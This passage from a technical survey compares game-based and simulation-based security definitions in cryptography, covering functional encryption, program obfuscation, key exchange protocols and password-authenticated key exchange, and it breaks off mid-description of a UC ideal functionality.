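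This works because a key reveals either the whole text or none of it, so the sender can mask the text with a hash. For most other functions, decryption has to compute something from the hidden data. Schemes for these functions usually rely on mathematical structure in the ciphertext, which a hash may destroy.

### Many keys and one short ciphertext

A later impossibility result uses a different attack, in which there is only one ciphertext and the attacker requests all its keys beforehand. It is due to Shweta Agrawal, Sergey Gorbunov, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Hoeteck Wee, in 2013, and Agrawal, Koppula and Waters, in *Impossibility of Simulation Secure Functional Encryption Even with Random Oracles*, describe the argument. It uses a *pseudorandom function* F, whose outputs look random to anyone who does not know a short secret seed. Each message is a seed s, and each key belongs to a point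 x and reveals F(s, x):

1. The attacker requests keys for random points x₁, …, x_q.
2. It chooses a random seed s and asks for an encryption of it.
3. It decrypts the ciphertext with every key and checks that the results are F(s, x₁), …, F(s, x_q).

In the real system, a short ciphertext is enough because s determines all the results. The simulator has to issue the keys before it has any information about s. It then receives the q results, but not s, and must find a ciphertext from which the keys it already issued produce those results.

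Suppose each result is one bit, the ciphertext has 10,000 bits and q is 20,000. Because the keys are already fixed, the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible ciphertexts can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results. If the results were truly random, the simulator would almost certainly fail. The actual results are only pseudorandom, but a simulator that succeeded with them could be used to distinguish F from a random function.

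The argument doesn't apply if the designer knows a maximum number of keys in advance, because the ciphertexts can then be made long enough. For this case, *Functional Encryption with Bounded Collusions via Multi-Party Computation* (Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee) constructs schemes for every efficiently computable function, using only ordinary public-key encryption and a simple kind of pseudorandom generator.

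De Caro, Iovino and four colleagues found a more general conversion in 2013. It turns any scheme for general functions that satisfies the game-based definition into one that satisfies a restricted simulation-based definition. The restricted definition limits how many ciphertexts the attacker receives and how many keys it requests before seeing them, but not how many keys it requests afterwards. The method resembles the use of an artificial witness in zero-knowledge proofs. Messages and keys contain space that honest users do not need, and the simulator uses it to store the answers that decryption must produce. Answers for earlier keys have to fit into the ciphertext. A later key can carry its own answers, but it needs one for each ciphertext, so the number of ciphertexts must be limited.

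The conversion gave cryptographers a reason to keep designing schemes that meet the game-based definition, even though the faulty hospital scheme also meets it. A scheme that meets the definition may still be insecure, but cryptographers can use it to build a more secure one.

### An attacker that stops consulting the oracle

De Caro and his colleagues also stated that a random oracle would remove all the limits. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters proved that it does not. A random oracle gives the simulator another place to store information, because decryption may consult the oracle after the simulator has learned the results. If the attacker always consulted the oracle, the simulator could supply everything it needed in the answers. If the attacker never did, decryption might fail even in the real system. The attacker in their proof therefore collects oracle answers first and then stops asking:

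1. It requests keys for many random points.
2. It encrypts seeds of its own, decrypts them with these keys, and records every oracle query and answer.
3. It asks for an encryption of a new random seed.
4. It decrypts this ciphertext with a small fraction of the keys, again recording the queries and answers.
5. It decrypts the ciphertext with the remaining keys without consulting the oracle. It looks up the answers in its record and makes up random ones for any that are missing.
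6. It checks whether most of these last results are correct.

In the real system, the record contains most of the answers that decryption needs, so the attacker has a noticeable chance of finding most results correct. In the ideal system, the simulator can store information about the results only in the ciphertext and the oracle answers at step 4. These are too small to hold all the remaining results, so the check almost always fails.

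When Agrawal, Koppula and Waters pointed out the contradiction, De Caro and his colleagues replied that they had already noticed a problem with their theorem. They revised it to start from a stronger game, in which the permitted functions may query the oracle. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters then showed that no scheme is secure in that game, so the revised theorem is true but can't be used to build a scheme.

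Agrawal, Koppula and Waters also proved that the random oracle does help with some combinations of keys and ciphertexts. For general functions, the position is as follows, where "limited" means that the designer fixes a maximum in advance:

| Keys before the ciphertexts | Ciphertexts | Keys afterwards | Without a random oracle | With a random oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | One | Impossible | Possible |
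| Limited | Limited | Unlimited | Possible | Possible |
| Unlimited | One | None | Impossible | Impossible |
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |

Anyone who runs such a scheme has to replace the oracle with a real hash function, and the older theorems then apply. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters suggest two reasons why the last column could still matter. Secure hardware might serve as the oracle, and a proof with an oracle could bring some real gain in security, between the game and full simulation, that nobody yet knows how to define.

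### Definitions between the two

In *Function Private Functional Encryption and Property Preserving Encryption*, Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether the impossibility of simulation leads to real attacks. They defined a very strong form of simulation-based security, which they call the "dream" security of functional encryption and which known theorems rule out. They then proved that an existing scheme, whose keys test whether the product of two vectors is zero, satisfies this definition in the *generic group model*. In this model, attackers can perform a group's operations but cannot exploit how a computer represents its elements. Any successful attack on the scheme would therefore have to use details that the model leaves out. This is good evidence that a failed simulation need not indicate a weakness, but the proof, like one with a random oracle, covers an idealised version of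 the scheme.

The same paper proposes a weaker definition for use without an idealised model. The simulator may learn f(x) for any function the attacker requested or had a reasonable chance of requesting under different random choices. The simulator can then prepare the ciphertext for keys the attacker is likely to request later. De Caro and Iovino independently developed a similar definition, in which the simulator rewinds the attacker and keeps what it learned from the abandoned runs.

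Both definitions imply security in the game, and their inventors designed them to reject schemes like the faulty hospital one. De Caro and Iovino proved that their definition is equivalent to the game for public-index schemes, without a random oracle. But they also found functions for which an attacker can keep forcing the simulator to rewind, so no scheme for general functions satisfies their definition with negligible error. Their definition added to what they called an "already messy scenario", and it is still unclear which definition a designer should adopt for a function that hides something computationally.

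### Programs as black boxes

Functional encryption hides data and reveals the result of a program, while an *obfuscator* hides the program itself by rewriting its code so that it still computes the same function but nobody can understand it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, began the theoretical study of whether this is possible. For example, if Alice discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, an obfuscator might let her sell a code-breaking program that used her method without revealing it. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption, they hoped one could create it in a similar way, by obfuscating the encryption program of a private-key scheme with the key inside and publishing the result.

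Ideally, having the obfuscated program would be like having a sealed box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. An obfuscator O has the *virtual black-box* property if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

|Pr[A outputs 1, given the code O(P)] − Pr[S outputs 1, given the ability to run P]|

is negligible in the size of P. The simulator knows the size of P and can run it on inputs of its choice, but cannot see any code.

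In this definition the attacker outputs only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question about P. If the attacker could output anything, it could output O(P), and a simulator cannot generally write a working copy of a program from a limited number of its outputs. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest natural version of the definition and proved that even this version is impossible to achieve.

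Their counterexample begins with two programs that contain the same random k-bit secrets, α and β:

- C returns β if its input is α, and a string of zeros for any other input.
- D takes the code of a program as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who has obfuscated versions of C and D runs the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C. The obfuscated C still returns β on input α, and the obfuscated D still tests for this, so the result is 1. Replacing C with a program Z that always returns zeros changes the result to 0, except in the rare case where β is all zeros.

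A simulator that can only run the programs cannot tell C from Z. To get a nonzero output from C, it would have to guess α, and with 128-bit secrets, 2⁶⁰ guesses succeed with probability about 2⁻⁶⁸. To get a 1 from D, it would have to supply the code of a program that returns β on α. C is such a program, but the simulator does not have its code.

To rule out obfuscators for single programs, Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program P, with P(0, x) = C(x) and P(1, x) = D(x). The attacker splits the obfuscated P into its C and D parts and runs the D part on the C part. This works directly for programs that accept inputs of any length. Circuits accept only inputs of a fixed length, so the obfuscated code may be too long for D to read.

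The proof for circuits avoids this by letting D process the code in small pieces. D supplies encryptions of the bits of α and performs basic logical operations on encrypted bits, so the attacker can run C on α one operation at a time without seeing α. D then checks whether the encrypted result is β. The construction needs a secure encryption scheme, which exists if one-way functions do. But an efficient obfuscator with the virtual black-box property would itself imply that one-way functions exist, so the theorem holds without any assumption.

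Unlike the failed simulations for functional encryption, the one for obfuscation comes with a harmful attack. In an extended version of the example, anyone with *any* program that computes the function can reconstruct the original source code, although running the program reveals almost nothing about that code. Barak and colleagues also constructed signature schemes that meet the usual definition of security, but whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that signs with it, so no method of obfuscation could protect the key.

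The theorem shows that no general-purpose obfuscator can guarantee the virtual black-box property for every program. The programs used to prove this are contrived, and the theorem does not show that anyone can extract Alice's factoring method from an obfuscated program.

### Comparing equivalent programs

Barak and colleagues proposed *indistinguishability obfuscation* as a weaker goal. As a game, it looks like this:

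1. The attacker chooses two programs of the same size that give the same output on every input.
2. The challenger obfuscates one of them, chosen at random.
3. The attacker guesses which one it was.

The impossibility proof does not apply to this game, because an extremely slow obfuscator passes it perfectly. The obfuscator searches all programs of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function as the original, so equivalent programs of that size have identical obfuscations. The open question was whether an efficient obfuscator could also pass.

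In this game, unlike the forgery game, the challenger may be unable to tell whether the attacker has followed the rules, because nobody knows an efficient way to check whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. A critic who claims a win may therefore also have to prove that the two programs are equivalent.

The rule that the programs must be equivalent resembles the rule that f(m₀) must equal f(m₁), and it leaves a similar gap. If every equivalent program reveals the secret, an obfuscator can pass the game and still reveal it, as happens with the program built from C and D. The game also guarantees nothing directly about programs that compute different functions, such as two login programs that accept different passwords.

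But if an equivalent program without the secret does exist, the game can protect the secret. Consider two programs that check a random password p:

- The first contains p, and accepts an input if it equals p.
- The second contains y = π(p), where π is a one-way permutation, and accepts an input x if π(x) = y.

The two programs accept the same input because π is one-to-one, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable after padding to the same size. An attacker that could find p in the obfuscated first program would also have to succeed with the second, or its success would tell the two apart. Anyone who knows y can write the second program, so the attacker could be used to invert π. The obfuscator therefore protects the password in the first program, even though the original code contains it openly. Here a one-to-one function provides the second program for the comparison, whereas in functional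 encryption it left the game with nothing to compare.

Barak and colleagues proved more generally that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O hides the differences between programs about as well as any other obfuscation method O′, known or unknown. For any program P, P and O′(P) compute the same function, so once P is padded to the length of O′(P), an attacker cannot tell O(P) from O(O′(P)). O(O′(P)) reveals no more than O′(P), because anyone who has O′(P) can apply O to it. This guarantee is relative and gives no protection where every other method fails.

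The game has been useful because designers can choose which program to obfuscate. They write one that has an equivalent version without the secret, and the security proof replaces one with the other. In functional encryption, an obvious way to make a key for f is to obfuscate a program that decrypts the ciphertext and outputs f of the message. But this program contains the master decryption key, and the game alone does not ensure that the obfuscator hides it.

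One remedy is to encrypt each message twice, under two different keys, and attach a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. The program checks the proof, then decrypts with only one of the two decryption keys. A program containing the other key would give the same outputs, so the attacker cannot tell which key is inside, much as the server in Feige and Shamir's login system could not tell which secret the user had kept.

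In the functional encryption game, the security proof can then consider a challenge that contains m₀ under the first key and m₁ under the second. The two versions of the program output f(m₀) and f(m₁), and the rules of the game make these equal. The versions are therefore still equivalent, and the proof can move from an encryption of m₀ to one of m₁ in small steps. (The full argument needs a special proof system, because the claim that both ciphertexts contain the same message is false at this point.)

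Boneh and colleagues called functional encryption for all efficiently computable functions the "grand challenge" of the field. De Caro and Iovino report that the first candidate schemes to meet the game-based definition for general functions, with no limit on the number of keys, were built from obfuscation. Agrawal, Koppula and Waters mention later conversions from functional encryption to indistinguishability obfuscation. The game-based definitions of the two primitives had similar gaps, but schemes that meet either one can be used to build schemes that meet the other.

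Indistinguishability obfuscation must be combined with other assumptions to give secure encryption. If every problem whose solutions are easy to check could be solved efficiently, the search for the alphabetically first program would also be efficient, and obfuscation would exist without secure encryption. *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2025) refers to a simple construction of one-way functions from an obfuscator that never makes errors. The construction obfuscates a program Z that always outputs 0. The one-way function's input is the obfuscator's random choices r, and its output is the obfuscated code.

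Anyone who could recover a suitable r from this code could also decide whether an arbitrary circuit C ever outputs 1. They would obfuscate C, with C and Z the same size, and use the same method to look for an r that turns Z into the resulting code. If C always outputs 0, its obfuscation looks like one of Z, so the method finds an r as usual. If C ever outputs 1, no such r exists, because every obfuscation of Z always outputs 0. Few cryptographers believe that an efficient program can decide this for all circuits.

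### Constructions in 2026

Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP* calls a landmark, because it relies on assumptions cryptographers have long studied. The weaker definition can therefore be achieved if those assumptions hold.

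A large quantum computer would break one of the assumptions, which concerns *bilinear maps*, a tool from the mathematics of elliptic curves. According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), nobody knows a construction that resists quantum attacks and rests on equally well-founded assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several less established candidates, including one based on the NTRU assumption from lattice cryptography and a new assumption called Equivocal LWE. A proof from a new assumption is less reassuring because fewer people have tried to break the assumption.

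There is no known construction from standard assumptions of an obfuscator for programs that run on quantum computers. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) proposes adapting local mixing, which repeatedly rewrites small parts of a circuit without changing what the whole circuit computes. The paper identifies properties that would make the method secure, but leaves open how to build an obfuscator that has them.

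## Key exchange, and what each kind of definition costs to write and prove

Key exchange lets two computers agree on a fresh secret key over a network that an attacker may control. Browsers and servers do this at the start of every secure connection, then encrypt their traffic with the key. Natural key exchange protocols can meet either kind of definition, so the choice depends mostly on how hard each is to write correctly and how much work its proofs take.

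### A game with many sessions

Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution*, gave the first definition of secure key exchange in the style of modern cryptography. By then researchers had published hundreds of papers on the problem, and many of the proposed protocols had proved flawed. One group had described attacks that use one session against another running at the same time, and had designed a protocol that withstood the attacks they considered. Bellare and Rogaway replied that it is easy to construct an insecure protocol that defeats every attack on such a list.

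In their model, the honest parties never communicate directly. The attacker receives every message and may deliver, alter, delay, replay or drop it. The game runs as follows:

1. The challenger gives the parties their long-term keys.
2. The attacker starts as many sessions as it likes, sends them messages and receives their replies. It can also ask for the key that a session has computed, which is called a *reveal* query.
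3. The attacker chooses a session to test. The challenger tosses a coin and returns either that session's key or a random string.
4. The attacker guesses which it received.

Reveal queries express the requirement that a leaked key should endanger only its own session. But the attacker could win trivially by revealing the key of the tested session or of its *partner*, the session at the other end of the connection, which has the same key. The definition therefore forbids both queries. A session is *fresh* if it has accepted and the attacker has revealed neither its key nor its partner's.

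Two sessions are partners if they had *matching conversations*, meaning each received what the other sent, except perhaps for the last message. Bellare and Rogaway also use this idea to define authentication, requiring that a party accept only if a session of the intended partner had a matching conversation. An attacker who faithfully relays every message can make both parties accept, but this doesn't break authentication because their conversations match.

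Bellare and Rogaway thought existing simulation-based ideas did not fit authentication. In some identification protocols, a party proves that it knows a secret, in the sense that a simulator could extract the secret from it. They considered this irrelevant to authentication, which requires that an honest party be able to prove its identity and that an impostor be unable to do so. Their definition also led to simpler protocols, because earlier designers, without a clear goal, had added unnecessary features.

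### Signed Diffie-Hellman in the game

Bellare and Rogaway's own protocols assume that the parties already share a long-term key. If Alice and Bob have only signing keys, and each knows the other's public key, they can use a signed version of the Diffie-Hellman exchange:

1. Alice picks a random x and sends γˣ.
2. Bob picks a random y. He sends γʸ and his signature on γˣ, γʸ and Alice's name.
3. Alice checks the signature and replies with her own signature on γʸ, γˣ and Bob's name, which Bob checks.

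Alice computes (γʸ)ˣ and Bob computes (γˣ)ʸ. Both equal γˣʸ, which is the session key.

Suppose that n users run q sessions in a group with N elements, and for now treat two sessions as partners if they have the same key. A simple game proof changes the game step by step:

1. Stop the game if two sessions pick the same exponent. This has probability at most q²/2N.
2. Stop the game if a session accepts a signature that the supposed signer never made. An attacker that causes this could win the forgery game, but the reduction must guess in advance whose signature the attacker will forge, and is right once in n times.
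3. Both γˣ and γʸ in the tested session now come from honest sessions. Guess at the start which two sessions these will be. The guess is right at least once in q² times.
4. In those two sessions, replace γˣʸ with γᶻ for a random z. An attacker that notices could tell γˣʸ from γᶻ, as in the ElGamal proof.
5. The session key is now as random as the string that the challenger might return instead, so the attacker is right exactly half the time.

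The attacker's advantage is therefore at most

q²/2N + n × (advantage against the signatures) + q² × (advantage against the Diffie-Hellman assumption).

For a billion sessions, q² is about 2⁶⁰. If the advantage against the Diffie-Hellman assumption is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the last term is at most about 2⁻⁶⁸. The proof extends easily to *forward secrecy*, where a session stays secure even if the attacker obtains the signing keys after it ends. Only step 2 changes, and only slightly, because a signature forged after the session ends cannot affect it.

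### The same protocol and a trusted party

A UC proof needs rules for the trusted party. One possible version is:

1. Alice and Bob each ask the trusted party for a key to share with the other, and it informs the attacker.
2. When the attacker first allows it to deliver a key, the trusted party picks a random k. If the attacker already controls Alice or Bob, the attacker chooses k.
3. The trusted party gives k to Alice and Bob when the attacker allows. If the attacker takes over one of them after this, it learns k.

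Most of the simulator's work is easy. It runs both honest programs with its own exponents and signing keys and shows the attacker the messages. It has the trusted party deliver each key when a real Alice or Bob would have accepted. The environment receives k instead of γˣʸ, and cannot tell the difference if the Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. The proof must also rule out forged signatures, so it repeats the main steps of the game proof. Brzuska, Cremers and colleagues (2024), in *Falsifiability, Composability, and Comparability of Game-based Security Models for Key Exchange Protocols*, attribute this similarity to the game already containing a simulation, which is an ordinary run of the protocol that ignores the key the attacker receives.

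The extra work comes from attackers who take over a party in the middle of a run and read its memory. If this happens before anyone has a key, the simulator reveals the exponent it used and sets k to γˣʸ. But suppose Alice has received k and the attacker takes over Bob before her last message reaches him. Bob's memory should contain y, which the simulator fixed when it sent γʸ. The environment can compute (γˣ)ʸ from Bob's memory and compare it with Alice's key. Because k is random, the two almost certainly differ, and the environment can recognise the ideal system.

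This is the commitment problem from encryption, and here too the failure does no harm, because an attacker who controls Bob would learn this session's key in either system. A small change to the protocol solves the problem if Bob computes the key as soon as he receives γˣ and erases y before he replies. His memory then contains only the key, so the simulator can hand over k. Alice must likewise erase x before she uses her key. The game proof did not require Bob to erase anything at a particular moment.

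The trusted party's rules can also be wrong. In *Initiator-Resilient Universally Composable Key Exchange*, Hofheinz, Müller-Quade and Steinwandt (2003) proved that no protocol can realise an ideal functionality from an earlier paper if attackers may take over parties during the run, although that paper had claimed that one could. Two natural protocols did realise a version with modified rules.

A designer may not need the full UC definition, because a key can be used safely without the requirements that only that definition imposes. In 2001, Canetti and Krawczyk developed a game for key exchange from Bellare and Rogaway's test and earlier work of their own. In *Universally Composable Notions of Key Exchange and Secure Channels* (2002), they showed that this game is strictly weaker than a fully idealised definition, but that a protocol that passes it still composes securely with arbitrary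 protocols. The key is safe for any application that needs a secret shared by two parties. Brzuska and colleagues describe passing such a game as implying a variant of UC security.

### Which sessions are partners

The game proof above treated sessions with the same key as partners. The same protocol can fail under Bellare and Rogaway's rule of matching conversations. The usual forgery game permits signature schemes in which anyone can turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. If the protocol uses such a scheme, the attacker can alter Bob's signature before it reaches Alice. Both still accept and compute γˣʸ, but their conversations no longer match, so they are not partners. The attacker may then reveal Bob's key, test Alice's session and compare Bob's key with the value the test returns.

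This attack is as harmless as flipping a ciphertext bit that decryption ignores. Brzuska and colleagues report that Yong Li and Sven Schäge used such attacks to find flaws in several published proofs.

Some games let whoever writes the proof choose the rule that decides which sessions are partners. The protocol is secure if it passes with *some* rule, so a critic must show that it fails with every rule. This removes one of the main advantages of a game, which is that a single attack refutes the claim. A strange rule can also decide the outcome. If all sessions are partners, the attacker cannot reveal any key, and a protocol whose keys are related can pass. If no sessions are partners, every protocol fails, because the attacker can reveal Bob's key and test Alice's.

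Brzuska and colleagues recommend the same-key rule and justify it with a theorem. If another rule pairs two sessions exactly when they have the same key, apart from rare errors, then an attacker's advantage under that rule differs from its advantage under the same-key rule by at most the probability of an error. A critic therefore needs only one attack under the same-key rule to refute security under every such rule.

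### Variants that cannot be ranked

An attacker may steal long-term keys, or the random choices a computer made for one session. Each new power gives the attacker trivial ways to win, which the game has to exclude. In the eCK game, an extension of Canetti and Krawczyk's, the attacker is allowed to learn a party's long-term key or its random choices for the tested session, but not both, since it could then run that party's program and compute the session key. If the tested session has no partner, the attacker is not allowed to learn the other party's long-term key either, because it may be impersonating that party. A version with forward secrecy lets the attacker learn that key after the session has accepted. Brzuska and colleagues describe a public-key version of the Bellare-Rogaway game, in which the attacker is not allowed to learn either party's long-term key or anyone's random choices.

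Giving the attacker more powers does not always make one game stronger than another. Canetti and Krawczyk's game lets the attacker read the internal state of some sessions. Several papers claimed that the eCK query for random choices was at least as strong. *Examining indistinguishability-based security models for key exchange protocols* (Cremers, 2011) compares these games, and related work by Cremers showed that the claim was wrong. A session's state can include results computed from both its random choices and its long-term key. The NAXOS protocol, which its designers had proved secure in the eCK game, fails if the attacker may also read session state.

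The two games are formally incomparable, partly because they identify partners differently, so a proof in one does not imply security in the other. *Formally and Practically Relating the CK, CK-HMQV, and eCK Security Models* (2009) also concludes that these two games and a third are incomparable, and gives attacks for each that the other two do not cover. "Secure key exchange" therefore has a fixed meaning only relative to a particular game, just as a simulation-based claim has one only relative to the trusted party's rules.

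### Exclusions derived from correctness

Cryptographers usually choose a game's exclusions by judgement. In *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* (2018), Rogaway and Zhang proposed deriving them from the scheme's correctness requirement. The designer states what a correct scheme must do and writes a real game and an ideal game without exclusions, which an attacker can easily tell apart. The challenger then stops answering as soon as the attacker asks a question to which correctness allows only one answer in the real game. Rogaway and Zhang call this *oracle silencing*.

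In the public-key encryption example, the challenger encrypts the attacker's message m in the real game and a string of zeros in the ideal game. In both games, it decrypts any ciphertext the attacker submits except the one it gave the attacker. Without this exception, the attacker could tell the games apart for any correct scheme by submitting that ciphertext, which would decrypt to m in the real game and to zeros in the ideal game.

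The resulting definition is equivalent to the usual one for chosen-ciphertext security. Earlier work had found four versions of the usual definition in use, not all of them equivalent. Rogaway and Zhang argue that two of the four are right because they exclude only the wins that correctness makes unavoidable, while the other two exclude more.

Rogaway and Zhang's main application is an encrypted channel that may lose, repeat or reorder messages. Existing definitions were complicated, and one group had changed part of its definition about a year after publishing it. With silencing, the two games stay the same for every type of channel, and the designer only lists the acceptable orders of arrival. If messages 1, 2 and 3 may arrive as 1, 3, 2, a correct receiver has to decrypt them in that order, and the challenger gives no answer when the attacker asks for those decryptions. This let Rogaway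 and Zhang define channels that tolerate reordering only up to a fixed lag. They note that messaging programs such as Signal seem to aim for this, though nobody had defined it before.

The attacker must be able to predict when the challenger will fall silent, because otherwise the silence would leak information. Suppose the challenger publishes π(x₀) and π(x₁), where π is a one-way permutation. It later picks one of the two inputs at random and returns a secret bit computed from it. But if both inputs have the same secret bit, only one answer is possible, so the challenger falls silent instead. The attacker learns from whether the challenger answers if the secret bits agree, which it could not have worked out alone. Rogaway and Zhang therefore require an efficient way to check whether an answer has only one possible value. They also assume that correct schemes never make errors.

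We cannot use correctness to decide whether a game is too strict. The encryption scheme with an ignored bit still fails the derived definition, because its correctness requirement does not cover altered ciphertexts. In key exchange, correctness explains why the attacker may not be given the partner's key, which must equal the tested key, but it does not determine which other secrets an attacker might plausibly steal.

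Brzuska and colleagues use silencing to enforce the exclusions in key exchange. Their challenger refuses any query that would make a tested session no longer fresh, and undoes its effects. The designer still has to write the rules for freshness. The original eCK game does not fully fit this method, because the attacker can test a session before the challenger can tell whether that session will count as fresh. The game instead invalidates the attacker's win afterwards if the session turns out not to be fresh.

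Rogaway and Zhang suggest that their approach might replace UC for some problems, with the ideal game in the role of the trusted party. They accept that it can be hard to work out in detail what a definition derived this way means, but they think the hidden complexity is much smaller than in UC.

### Using the key in another protocol

The key-exchange game does not mention the protocol that will use the key, so security in the game alone does not guarantee that the two protocols are secure together. *Composability of Bellare-Rogaway Key Exchange Protocols* (Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues, 2011) proves that a protocol secure in the Bellare-Rogaway game can supply keys to any protocol that needs a shared symmetric key. The theorem's one condition is that it must be possible to tell from public information which sessions have the same key.

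The proof replaces the session keys with random ones, one at a time. An attacker that noticed a replacement could win the key-exchange game. Once all the keys are random, the security of the combination follows from the security of the protocol that uses them. The reduction has to know which sessions belong together, because it must give the same random key to both ends of a connection.

The condition excludes some reasonable protocols. Suppose Alice and Bob encrypt every message of a secure key exchange, using a scheme that lets anyone turn a ciphertext into a fresh-looking one with the same content. An attacker can run two sessions between them, refresh all the ciphertexts and choose which session receives each one. An observer then can't tell which of Alice's sessions shares a key with which of Bob's, although the keys are as secret as before. In 2024, Brzuska and colleagues extended the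 composition theorem to such protocols by allowing the attacker to ask the challenger whether two sessions have the same key.

They also reduced the security loss from replacing keys one at a time. In the 2011 theorem, the attacker's advantage against the key exchange is multiplied by n²s, where n is the number of users and s the number of sessions per user. For a million users with 1,000 sessions each, this factor is 10¹⁵, or about 2⁵⁰. Designers would have to compensate with larger parameters, which make the protocol slower.

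The factor arises because the original game has only one test. The 2024 game lets the attacker test many sessions and uses a single coin for all of them, so the challenger returns either all the real keys or only random ones. The proof can then replace every key at once:

advantage against the combination ≤ advantage against the key exchange + advantage against the protocol that uses the key.

Here the advantage against the key exchange is the difference between the attacker's behaviour with real keys and with random keys. Allowing many tests with a separate coin for each would not help, because the attacker would receive a mixture of real and random keys. Using a single coin for all tests does not necessarily make the key exchange harder to analyse. For a version of NAXOS, Brzuska and colleagues obtained the same bound that an earlier proof had obtained with one test.

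These theorems provide much of the expected benefit of composition without a simulator, but they cover only protocols that use the session key as a shared symmetric key and have game-based definitions of their own. The UC theorem covers any larger protocol, and researchers don't have to prove a new version of it for each game.

### Protocols in use

The usual game can reject a protocol that has no known weakness, as TLS shows. In the versions cryptographers studied around 2012, the parties already used the new key to protect the last messages of the exchange. An attacker who tests a session receives either the real key or a random string, and can try it on those messages. Only the real key works, so the attacker wins without having learned anything about the key beforehand. *Less is More* (Brzuska, Fischlin and colleagues, 2012) proposed a weaker game that admits more protocols of this kind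 and still has a general composition theorem.

The current version, TLS 1.3, computes its key from a hash of the whole conversation, so sessions with the same key almost certainly had the same conversation, and the two main rules for identifying partners agree. In their 2024 comparison of definitions, Brzuska and colleagues list an analysis of TLS 1.3 as game-based. That analysis allows many tests but uses a separate coin for each, so a composition proof based on it would still have to replace the keys one at a time.

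Küsters and Rausch (2017), in *A Framework for Universally Composable Diffie-Hellman Key Exchange*, chose simulation to avoid repeating reductions. Cryptographers normally have to reduce the security of each new protocol to that of its signatures, encryption and other components. Küsters and Rausch provide an ideal functionality that performs these operations, including Diffie-Hellman exchange, so much of a protocol can be analyzed without reductions. Their examples are ISO 9798-3 (a standard close to the signed exchange above), SIGMA, and OPTLS (a design that influenced TLS 1.3).

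Game proofs can reuse work in a similar way. Brzuska and colleagues divide the challenger's program into three parts: one for the key exchange, one for the protocol that uses the key, and one that stores keys for both. To replace the keys, their proof treats the protocol that uses them as part of the attacker. It then treats the key exchange as part of the attacker and applies the security of the protocol that uses the keys. Each step only regroups the same program text, and proof assistants can check such steps automatically.

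## Password protocols and signatures, where the ideal specification was wrong

Key exchange protocols usually rely on long-term keys, which people cannot memorise. *Password-authenticated key exchange* lets two computers that initially share only a password agree on a strong secret key. Its UC definition, from 2005, covers reused and mistyped passwords, which the earlier game-based definition leaves out. However, a protocol in which the two computers never communicate also satisfies the UC definition. An early ideal functionality for digital signatures was instead too strict for any scheme to realise.

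### One guess per session

Suppose Alice logs in by encrypting a fixed greeting with her password. An eavesdropper can record the ciphertext and try decrypting it with each word in a dictionary until the greeting appears. This is an *offline* attack, and nobody can detect it or slow it down. No protocol can prevent the *online* version, in which the attacker picks a password, runs the protocol with the server and sees whether the password works. The aim is therefore to make the attacker take part in a new session for every guess.

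Bellovin and Merritt suggested a way to do this in 1992. In a version called EKE2, Alice and the server encrypt the messages of a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the password:

1. Alice picks a random x and sends her name and an encryption of γˣ.
2. The server picks a random y and sends an encryption of γʸ.
3. Both decrypt what they received and compute γˣʸ. The session key is a hash of the two names, γˣ, γʸ and γˣʸ.

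An eavesdropper who decrypts the first message with the wrong password gets another group element that looks as random as γˣ, and so cannot rule out any password. To test a guess, the attacker has to send its own message, encrypted with the guessed password, and find out whether it ends up with the same key as the other side.

### A game with a password generator

*Authenticated Key Exchange Secure against Dictionary Attacks* (Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway, 2000) adapted the Bellare-Rogaway game for key exchange to passwords. Before the attack begins, a *password generator* chooses a password for every client and gives each server a matching entry. The attacker has much the same powers as in the original game, and can also request a record of an honest run. The game counts these requests separately from the messages the attacker sends, because a server can notice many failed logins but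 can't detect eavesdropping.

The usual threshold does not work here. With a million possible passwords, an attacker who guesses once succeeds with probability one in a million, which does not shrink as keys grow, so it isn't negligible. Bellare and colleagues therefore define only the attacker's advantage, and judge a protocol by how the advantage grows. For EKE2 with N equally likely passwords, chosen independently, they prove that it is at most

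(messages the attacker sends)/N + terms that a suitable group makes negligible.

The proof treats the cipher and the hash as ideal. If there are a million possible passwords, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has an advantage of about 0.1%. Recording honest runs does not increase the first term of the bound on that advantage.

People do not choose passwords uniformly or independently. The generator in the game can be any algorithm, so one could state a similar theorem for another distribution, but someone has to specify that distribution in advance. The game also contains only runs of this one protocol, so it does not cover a client who reuses the password on a website that leaks it, and honest clients in the game never mistype their passwords.

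The last omission can hide a serious flaw. Suppose that, as part of an otherwise secure protocol, the client encrypts the typed password with the server's public key and sends it to the server. If the password is wrong by one letter, the server replies with the correct one, unencrypted. Suppose also that any two passwords in the dictionary differ in at least three letters. Any string the attacker submits is then within one letter of at most one password, so each attempt still tests only one password, and the protocol can meet the game-based definition. But if Alice mistypes one letter, anyone listening on the network can read her correct password in the server's reply.

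### Passwords chosen by the environment

Canetti, Halevi and colleagues (2005), in *Universally Composable Password-Based Key Exchange*, replaced the generator with the UC environment. Their trusted party works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob each give the trusted party a password. It tells the attacker that they have started, but nothing about the passwords. Both sessions are now *fresh*.
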